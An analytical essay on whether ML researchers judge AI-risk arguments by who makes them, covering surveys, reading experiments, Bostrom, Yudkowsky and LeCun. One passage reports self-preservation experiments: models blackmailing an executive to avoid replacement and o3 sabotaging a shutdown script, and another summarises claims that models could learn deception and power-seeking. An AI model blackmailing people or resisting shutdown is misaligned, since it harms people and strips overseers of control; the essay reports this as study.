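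People also disliked alarm. They were less likely to take Hobbhahn seriously when he opened with extinction than when he opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing why a neural network does what it does. Many of the conversations did turn to extinction, often after half an hour, when the listener had heard some reasons and had had time to form an opinion of Hobbhahn.

The format of the material seemed to matter too. PhD students and postdocs took papers seriously, even unreviewed preprints, but tended not to take blog posts seriously. That looks like a response to a credential, which is odd because anyone with a little academic standing can post a preprint. But papers also tend to have more references and fewer gaps in the argument than blog posts, so the readers may have preferred the better writing. One of the three write-ups that Hobbhahn found most useful to send,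 Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, was a series of forum posts.

By 2022, Hobbhahn found these conversations much easier than three years earlier, and gave several possible reasons. The pitch had improved, and a PhD student gets more trust than a master's student. Respected academics had begun to work on safety, so Hobbhahn could cite them. AI had also become good enough for people to picture the danger. Hobbhahn's recollections can't separate the effect of the messenger from the effects of the message and the date.

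Most of those who agreed that the problem was serious carried on with their research, and some looked for ways to describe their existing work as safety. They knew that a move into AI safety could hurt their careers. Similarly, only 15% of Gates's interviewees reported a new action. A messenger who persuades an ML researcher that the risk is serious may therefore not persuade them to start working on AI safety.

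### Twenty-eight researchers rate eight texts

Later in 2022 Gates and Collin Burns, an ML researcher, compared different authors directly. They showed introductory material on AI safety to 28 authors, picked at random from those who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. The participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gave this order:

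| Place | Text or talk | Author, and their work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *More Is Different for AI* (2022) | Jacob Steinhardt, ML professor |
| 2 | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022) | Vael Gates, who had interviewed ML researchers |
| 3 | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* (2022) | Sam Bowman, language-model researcher |
| 4 | *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* (2021) | John Schulman, ML researcher at OpenAI |
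| 5 | *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) | Stuart Russell, computer science professor |
| 6 | *Current Work in AI Alignment* (2019) | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher |
| 7 | *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* (2021) | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at Open Philanthropy |
| 8 | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2021) | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher at Open Philanthropy |

Gates and Burns treated second and third place as roughly tied, and fourth and fifth as well. They concluded that ML researchers preferred technical material written by and for people like themselves. The three lowest-ranked items were favorites among effective altruists, so effective altruists who sent ML researchers their own favorites may have been choosing badly.

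In their written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers. These requests are the most direct evidence in any of these studies that ML researchers care who is speaking. The participants also disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear, and wanted realistic, non-speculative material backed by experiments.

The ranking is weak evidence about which messengers researchers believe. The participants read only the introduction and first three posts of Steinhardt's series, whose main point is that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow. These posts barely argue for existential risk. A LessWrong reader pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have ranked first. Gates and Burns asked whether people liked and agreed with each text, not whether it changed their minds, and an author can easily win agreement by avoiding the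 disputed claims.

Gates's second place also counts against a simple preference for ML authors. Gates was not an ML researcher, and the talk was openly about alignment and catastrophic risk. However, it reported what other ML researchers thought about those topics, so participants were hearing their colleagues' views secondhand. Most participants probably also knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that this affected the result much, since they had been willing to criticize in their comments.

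Christiano, who had published influential ML research, came sixth. Russell, who was much better known than Gates, came fifth with an essay that was eight years old. Both should have ranked higher if credentials had decided the order. But with 28 raters, a different sample might have changed the whole order except the top and bottom.

### Field's reading experiment

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closest to an experiment on messengers, because participants were randomly assigned different readings. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that supported the study.

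The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read one randomly chosen passage and then rated the same statements again. The passage came from one of four sources:

- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the essay that had come fifth for Gates and Burns
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by the computer engineer Bill Joy, a famous warning that dwells mostly on other technologies
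- *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid account of rapid progress in the near future
- a *WIRED* news article by Will Knight about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline

Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four. Respondents' overall concern about AI risk rose slightly after reading, but this change and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. Field took this as a sign that ML researchers hold settled worldviews that a short text doesn't shift.

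Random assignment makes the four groups of readers comparable, but the passages differ in much more than their authors. Russell explains a mechanism, Aschenbrenner extends trends on a graph, and Joy writes about a different danger. Field chose Russell partly as a "highly esteemed expert" but doesn't say whether readers saw his name. Some readers' complaints were plainly about the content. One wrote that, by the same logic, transistors would eventually shrink below the size physics allows. That is a fair objection to the graph regardless of who drew it.

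### Do researchers know the arguments?

Before the reading, Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results that 21% includes only those who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had heard only the term.

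| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimization (choosing a model by its average error on the training data) | 43% |
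| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method for yes-or-no predictions) | 2% |

Empirical risk minimization is a standard idea in ML theory, so someone who doesn't know a term may still know the idea it names. In the same survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, so some respondents accepted a central part of instrumental convergence without recognizing the term.

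Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, because people who knew the terms were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23 for knowing the term "instrumental convergence", so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI read more about it. The sample also included safety researchers, who knew the terms and worried a lot, and their presence alone would have produced some correlation.

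According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who lack the background to judge an argument rely more on the author's reputation. An ML researcher who is new to the argument for instrumental convergence may therefore be more easily persuaded by a famous author than one who made up their mind about it years ago. Nobody has tested this on ML researchers, but an experimenter could do so by asking participants how familiar they are with the argument before showing them material by different authors.

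### How many readers would it take?

Field's null result doesn't mean that the author makes no difference, because the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The usual approximation for two groups of equal size is

smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

SD is the standard deviation of the answers, and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

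Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading to the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. The standard deviations of Field's nine statements ran from 1.03 to 1.32, so I take 1.2 as a middle value. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two passages at the 5% significance level, their average ratings would have had to differ by about 2.8 × 1.2 × √(2/22), or one point on a five-point scale. That is roughly the distance from "neutral" to "agree", and few five-minute readings on any subject change professionals' views that much.

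Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 250 readers per passage, or 500 for two passages. About 8% of Field's invitations produced finished surveys, and at that rate an experimenter would have to email more than 6,000 researchers.

Asking people the same question before and after they read lets a study detect smaller differences in belief change, because much of the variation between people cancels out. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, which is a guess, the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.76. A study with 22 readers per passage could then detect a difference between passages of about 0.64 points in average change, and one with about 100 per passage could detect 0.3. Readers could rate how convincing a passage was only once, so this method doesn't help with that rating, and Russell's lead there is still subject to the one-point limit.

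Javdani and Chang's study of economists gives some idea of how large a name effect to expect. Changing or removing a mainstream economist's name shifted agreement by a fifth to a third of a standard deviation, or about 0.24 to 0.4 points on Field's scale. A simple comparison would need about 390 people per name to detect the smaller effect and about 140 to detect the larger. Field would probably have missed an effect of that size among ML researchers, as would Gates and Burns.

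### Swapping the names

When Gates and Burns posted their results in 2022, a commenter on LessWrong suggested that status might explain many of the complaints. The commenter argued that a claim that seems deep coming from someone you respect seems "speculative" and "philosophical" coming from a stranger, and proposed an author-swap experiment in which some readers would see Cotra's essay under the name of a leading ML researcher.

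If readers found the essay less speculative under that name, part of the original complaint was about Cotra. Otherwise, the complaint was about the essay, and recruiting a more famous author to say the same thing would be wasted effort. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but didn't expect to have the money, time or access to researchers needed to run the test.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown ML researchers the same AI risk material under different authors' names. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured changes of opinion at a Harvard book event, but everyone there heard the same speakers. The method works well enough on other questions. *Nobel and novice* used it on finance reviewers, and *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a version in which people and AI models chose between literary passages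 written by a human and by GPT-4. With the labels hidden, the AI judges picked the GPT-4 passages 49.4% of the time, close to chance. When the experimenters reversed the labels, crediting the GPT-4 passages to a human, the AI judges picked those passages 61.5% of the time.

That experiment also had a problem that would be worse with AI risk. One label named the celebrated French writer Raymond Queneau and the other named a program, so the labels differed in prestige as well as in whether the author was human, and the researchers had to repeat the test with plainer wording. Replacing Yudkowsky's name with Hinton's would simultaneously change the author's technical expertise, fame, community and presumed beliefs. To find out which of these mattered, an experimenter could use unfamiliar names with short descriptions, such as "a professor of machine learning", "a philosopher" or "an employee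 of an AI company", and include a group that was told nothing about the author.

Putting a false name on a text also deceives the participants, and ML researchers may recognize a well-known essay. The finance experiment avoided the deception by naming only one of the paper's two real authors. An AI risk study could do something similar with *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), whose authors include Hinton and Bengio as well as much less famous researchers such as Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann. Half the readers could see an extract under a famous name and half under a less famous one, and both attributions would be true, though incomplete.

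The easiest way to test the effect of an author's name may be to show some respondents the Russell passage without his name. AI Impacts already gives randomly chosen respondents different wordings of other questions. In 2023, 1,322 researchers answered the question about the importance of the problem Russell describes. If half of them had seen the passage without his name, the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points in the share who called the problem at least very important. That would measure what one respected computer scientist's name adds to one short argument. Testing whether a less welcome name makes the argument less persuasive would require another group of readers.

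## Why did philosophers' arguments meet resistance?

Much of the early case for worrying about AI came from philosophy, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to its largest audience. The book was a *New York Times* best-seller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. But in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom, Raffi Khatchadourian (2015) noted that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI.

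### How *Superintelligence* argues

Bostrom built on an idea that I. J. Good described in the 1960s. A machine that is better than people at designing machines could design a better version of itself, and that version could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom argued that if it happened quickly, one system might become so much more capable than the rest that nobody could stop it.

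Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so such a system could be brilliant without being kind, and its only goal could be to make paperclips. Instrumental convergence implies that it would also have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Its makers would therefore have to solve the "control problem", getting the machine to do what they want, before they built it. Bostrom feared that solving this problem would take longer than building the machine.

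The book supports these steps mostly with thought experiments and extreme cases, such as a machine that pursues one fixed goal with almost unlimited skill. It opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to protect them and put off learning how to tame owls until they have found an owl egg. Real programs appear mainly as illustrations. In 1981 the program Eurisko taught itself a naval war game and won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. After the organizers changed the rules, it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Bostrom in effect asks what such a program would do if it were superintelligent and connected to the internet.

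An advantage of arguing this way is that the conclusions don't depend on how the machine works, so they could apply to systems that nobody had invented in 2014. But the book contained no experiments for ML researchers to repeat, no code for them to run, and little about neural networks, which were already taking over the field.

### What AI researchers said at the time

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most famous retort, though he was answering warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking, not Bostrom's book. In an early 2015 interview, republished in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. He also argued that human-level AI was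 distant and would need very different algorithms, because translation programs were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference a year later, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

Others told Khatchadourian much the same. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it "ridiculous" to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, accepted that the field would one day face profound philosophical questions. But he said, seven years before ChatGPT came out, that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Geoffrey Hinton did not expect AI like that before 2070, but he shared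 some of Bostrom's worry, remarking that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, objected to the believers themselves. He thought the debate was really about religion, and that people were using end-of-the-world stories to cope with being human.

Past disappointments may explain some of the impatience. Early AI programs had worked in the laboratory but failed in everyday situations, funding had dried up more than once, and researchers had retreated to narrower tasks such as vision and speech. An AI researcher argues in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that after several such setbacks, most of the field had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded. A philosopher predicting superintelligence may have sounded like another person overselling AI.

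Researchers also doubted the idea before Bostrom's book came out. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss AI's long-term effects. Most were skeptical of an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped organize the discussion, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Some panelists suspected that transhumanists, who hope technology will transform human bodies and minds, had created a false sense of urgency, and Bostrom was a leading transhumanist.

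### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 the AAAI sent its fellows an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are people with a long record of significant contributions to AI. The single question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives their answers:

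| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him. He wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

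Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's poll had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought the dates in his own expert surveys were, if anything, too early, and said in the book that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near. Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of the fellows thought superintelligence was inevitable. Dafoe and Russell added that dismissing dangers more than 25 years away would also mean ignoring the worst of climate change.

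The poll does matter for Ng's question of whether to work on the problem yet, but the answer also depends on how long the work would take. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of the research, replying to critics, said they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start anyway because they thought making it safe would take several decades. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 could agree with them or with Ng, and Etzioni's question would not have shown which.

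Dafoe and Russell's own evidence was not much stronger. They cited a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the top-cited AI researchers who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 of the 100 top-cited researchers replied, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction.

The AI Impacts survey of the same year offers a better comparison. It showed ML researchers Russell's genie passage, and about two thirds called the problem at least moderately important. Russell's argument is close to Bostrom's but doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, so researchers may have responded well because of its author, its milder content or the wording of the question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, has criticized asking directly about extinction, telling Scientific American that such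 questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat.

### Engineering and philosophy

Jacob Steinhardt, the ML professor whose essays came first in Gates and Burns's comparison, thinks the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence. In *More is different for AI* he contrasts an "Engineering" approach to safety with a "Philosophy" approach. People who take the Engineering approach examine current and past systems for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to grow. Those who take the Philosophy approach reason about the limit of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems.

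Engineers and philosophers can agree that a problem exists and still see it very differently. Both expect ML systems to pursue the wrong objectives, but engineers believe this because of cases like Facebook's recommender system, and philosophers because of conceptual arguments like Bostrom's, which also suggest that the problem could end in extinction. Both also care how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions. But a philosopher may regard a self-driving car's mistakes as temporary, since more data should fix them, and worry instead about situations where people can't supply the right data even in principle.

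Steinhardt reports that committed engineers find the Philosophy approach confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most Engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. Both criticisms have merit. A thought experiment may rest on a false assumption that no measurement will expose, and even a flawless experiment on today's models may mislead because ML systems have repeatedly gained new abilities just by getting bigger.

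In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt recommends predicting future systems by comparing them with current ML systems, human beings and perfect optimizers such as the paperclip maximizer. The comparison with perfect optimizers is useful because it leads to different mistakes from the other two, but it leaves out most of what researchers know about neural networks, including that they often generalize in natural ways. Steinhardt thinks thought experiments are good for identifying big problems but bad for working out the details an engineer needs to solve them.

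A reader of another post in the series, *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, noted that all of Steinhardt's examples of sudden change had come from engineering, and asked for evidence that the philosophical approach had ever predicted better. Steinhardt answered that the two approaches had different strengths. He guessed, from his impression of his colleagues, that ML researchers by default relied on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he argued for something closer to an even split.

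### The author, the method and the premises

A researcher who dismissed *Superintelligence* may have objected to its author, its method or its premises, and only the first of these is a reaction to the messenger.

Some objections were clearly about the philosopher making the argument. According to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, one anonymous AAAI fellow called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find existential threats, and was tempted to compare him to Donald Trump. Etzioni printed the comparison and later apologized to Bostrom for it. The rest of the remark is a reason to give Bostrom's word little weight, but not to reject an argument that the fellow could have checked.

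Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied his subject, and that academics stayed away because they didn't want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". His own plan to have a company freeze his body after death probably made the subject's reputation worse. But nobody seems to have measured how much any of this mattered to ML researchers.

The complaint about method is that no observation could prove the argument wrong. "I am a scientist," Etzioni told Khatchadourian. "Show me the evidence." The same complaint would apply if an engineer had written the book, but readers may be quicker to call an argument untestable when it comes from a philosopher.

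Most of the named researchers objected to the arguments' premises. Etzioni, in *AI will empower us not exterminate us*, wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will form its own goals. Ng saw no path from existing software to anything dangerous. These public statements may not fully reflect private motives, since criticizing an argument sounds better than disparaging the person who made it.

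Philosophers have attacked the premises too, and Bostrom's profession could not have put them off. Agar (2016) replied to Bostrom in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* that people have good reason to expect solutions to some problems that are unsolved today. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, questioned several of the classic arguments in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, though he still thought AI safety was a better thing to work on than most.

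ML researchers still disagreed about the premises a decade after the book. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Respondents who agreed with one tended to agree with the other, and to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The survey also found that 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Ng had made the same objection, which has become much harder to defend.

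### What happened to the predictions?

Defenders of *Superintelligence* say that its premises are true or false no matter who wrote them. Russell told Khatchadourian that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom raised weren't real. That is a fair answer to name-calling but a weaker one to Etzioni, who wanted a reason to believe in the problems. Some of the premises, such as how fast a system could improve itself, are also partly technical, and a reader who can't judge them may reasonably prefer the opinion of someone who builds such systems.

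By 2025, defenders of these arguments could point to experiments. Anthropic tested 16 leading models as email agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the company's emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The same year, the nonprofit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3, while working through math problems, sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

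Both experiments fit the prediction that a system will resist shutdown because shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal. But Anthropic had designed its scenario to leave the model few other options, and models train on many stories about machines that fight for survival. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the resistance in the shutdown experiment disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They concluded that the models had been confused about what their users wanted. This doesn't refute Bostrom, whose imagined machine also resists only to finish its job and needs no wish to live, but a clearer prompt would not have stopped that machine from resisting.

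Other early assumptions have proved less accurate. Steinhardt notes that the first thought experiments imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, although many systems with a range of abilities were more likely. Several companies now sell models of similar strength. ML researchers in 2014 should have taken the book seriously without accepting all of it.

### Bostrom's email and the end of his institute

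In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. The email said that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and it contained a racial slur. Bostrom called the email disgusting, but critics said his apology did not clearly reject the claim about intelligence. Oxford condemned the email and opened an investigation.

Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and Bostrom left the university. The institute blamed years of conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. That conflict began well before the email became public, although the email may have made the institute harder to save.

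It is unclear whether either event changed ML researchers' views. AI Impacts surveyed them nine months after the apology, and Field did so after the closure, but neither asked about Bostrom. Slightly more of the AI Impacts respondents saw at least a moderately important problem in Russell's passage in 2023 than in 2022, so the email can't have caused a large fall in concern unless something else offset it, as the release of ChatGPT about six weeks before the apology could have done. The surveys also didn't test how researchers would have received the same argument from Bostrom.

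### Philosophers at machine learning conferences

Some later philosophers have moved closer to ML. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI came last in Gates and Burns's comparison, now presents some of his ideas in the field's terms. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he connects philosophy with "out-of-distribution generalization", or how a system handles cases unlike those it trained on. He argues that people use philosophy to decide how to extend their concepts to new situations, and that AI systems will have to do a lot of this. But the essay is a forum post, and ML researchers tend to take papers more seriously.

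Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, co-wrote the paper that introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at NeurIPS in 2020. That is an excellent ML credential, but researchers could accept the paper without accepting a philosophical argument about extinction.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, published at ICLR in 2024, argues that a network trained on human feedback could learn to deceive people for higher reward, develop goals that reach beyond its training, and seek power to achieve them. Bostrom had made similar claims, but this paper starts from how companies train models and cites experiments. Its lead author, Richard Ngo, had studied philosophy and computer science, and wrote it with the ML researchers Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, so they were supposed to judge the argument without knowing that anyone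 with a background in philosophy was involved. But the paper had been online as a preprint since 2022, so some of them may have known anyway.

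## How do researchers receive self-taught writers?

Bostrom had a doctorate and a post at Oxford when he wrote *Superintelligence*, but Eliezer Yudkowsky has never had either and never went to college. According to the New Statesman (2025), he left mainstream schooling at 11 because of some form of burnout, and he found his subject through popular books, science fiction and online message boards. His institute, MIRI (originally the Singularity Institute), published most of its work on its own website and on LessWrong. For years it studied the mathematics of idealized agents rather than neural networks.

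An ML researcher might discount Yudkowsky because he has no degree or because he has done no ML research. The two reasons are hard to separate, since most people who lack one qualification also lack the other.

### Recruits and skeptics

According to Transformer, many prominent alignment researchers say that Yudkowsky's essays or his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* helped bring them into the field. He also influenced companies he now wants to stop. Alton recounts in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Sam Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky himself set out to build human-level AI before deciding that it might be deadly. Transformer's *Book Review* of his 2025 book calls his warnings about AI's power intoxicating as well as alarming, and some readers evidently believed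 him about the power and set out to build it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's blunt predictions have led some people to dismiss him as an extremist or a crank, according to a 2025 profile in DT Next. The qualities that put these people off may also attract others. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* thought his writings "exude the arrogance of the autodidact" and found this part of their charm. The claim that experts have missed the most important problem in the world may appeal more to a student choosing a career than to one of those experts.

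That is a guess, and nobody has counted how many future researchers the essays attracted or put off. The people they attracted are much easier to find, because they went on to work in AI safety and tell interviewers how they got there, while researchers who gave up on the essays early have no reason to mention it.

### Before 2015

A few established researchers engaged with Yudkowsky early. The third edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, published in 2009, discussed his idea of "Friendly AI", which designers would make safe from the start rather than fix later. But this was unusual. The charity evaluator GiveWell began its investigation of AI risk by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the subject, according to its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*.

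Many researchers may not have heard the arguments. In a 2011 phone call with GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who donated to the institute, said that the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of the issues (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

The researchers who did hear these writers were mostly unconvinced. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user who had donated to the institute, asked 37 experts about AI risk. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that most seemed to find human extinction from human-level AI implausible. Their median estimate gave such AI an even chance of arriving by 2035, so they did not think it was especially far off. They often objected to the arguments themselves. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, thought that every story about a machine rapidly rewriting itself into a superintelligence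 contained wrong or unsupported assumptions. Another expert said that demanding proof that an AI would be friendly was like demanding proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin.

The most detailed early criticism came from a prospective funder. In 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. A LessWrong reader republished the part about the organization itself as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. Karnofsky complained that the institute published little and had few impressive endorsements for such enormous claims. When GiveWell had asked about endorsements the year before, the institute's biggest names were two investors, Tallinn and Peter Thiel, according to GiveWell's interview notes (2011).

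Karnofsky enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well, but said they didn't prove that he reasoned well, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that the writer could play. He wanted to see commercial success, prestigious awards or clear innovations, all of which a person could achieve without a degree. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, largely agreed with the complaints. He conceded that the institute hadn't clearly answered in writing the ones he thought were wrong.

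### What reviewers made of MIRI's papers

Four years later, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had helped to set up, arranged for technical experts to review five of MIRI's best recent papers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), its technical advisers thought MIRI's main research agenda had limited potential to reduce the risk compared with other work. They agreed that the agenda was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", partly because MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem.

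These reviewers had read the work and judged its content, and the worry about deep learning now looks well founded. The next review was very positive. It covered MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and it was one reason the funder gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years in 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) says the reviewer was an ML researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding.

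Yudkowsky still had no degree, but MIRI had now produced a result that an outside expert could check and admire. This is only one reviewer, though, who was already interested in AI safety. Technical researchers also still cite MIRI. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a paper on learning theory, cites several MIRI papers, though that doesn't mean its authors share MIRI's view of the risk.

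### The TIME article

In March 2023 an open letter signed by Bengio, Russell and many others called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the proposal was too weak. In an article for TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Otherwise, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

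A reporter put that phrase to the White House press secretary, who couldn't suppress a laugh. David Krueger, an AI professor, responded in *Facing AI extinction* that it was, unfortunately, not crazy to worry. So at least one ML researcher publicly took the possibility seriously while the messenger was being laughed at.

Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter that April. In that exchange and other posts from the period, he raised several kinds of objection.

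LeCun objected to Yudkowsky's tone, accusing him of scaremongering that was already hurting people. Yudkowsky replied that an employee of Facebook was in no position to complain about depressed teenagers. LeCun also stated the credentials objection clearly, writing that scientists learn not to delude themselves by doing a PhD, getting their research past an adviser and surviving peer review.

LeCun also argued that corporations can already do more than any one person, and that societies control them through law. He said an AI would try to dominate people only if someone designed it to, which engineers obviously wouldn't do. Yudkowsky thought a corporation was a poor guide to a superintelligence, because he doubted that all of Meta's employees put together were more brilliant in every way than the mathematician John von Neumann. LeCun's argument also assumes that engineers can reliably give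 a system the goals they intend, which is the point in dispute.

LeCun would almost certainly have disagreed with Yudkowsky even if Yudkowsky had held a doctorate. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he and Andrew Ng also rejected the open letter, which made a far milder proposal and had much more distinguished signatories. But credentials may have affected how charitably LeCun read people. When told that Bengio had signed the letter, he said he doubted that Bengio had a "Yuddite-style" fear of a sudden, uncontrollable takeover. He looked for a moderate interpretation of his fellow laureate's worries and used Yudkowsky's name for the version he considered absurd.

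LeCun's opinion hasn't softened. The Decoder quotes him calling groups of AI doomsayers "apocalyptic cults", and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". But he is one unusually outspoken researcher, and no survey seems to have asked ML researchers what they thought of the TIME article.

### The 2025 book

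Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that training gives AI systems aims nobody chose, and that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would therefore kill everyone.

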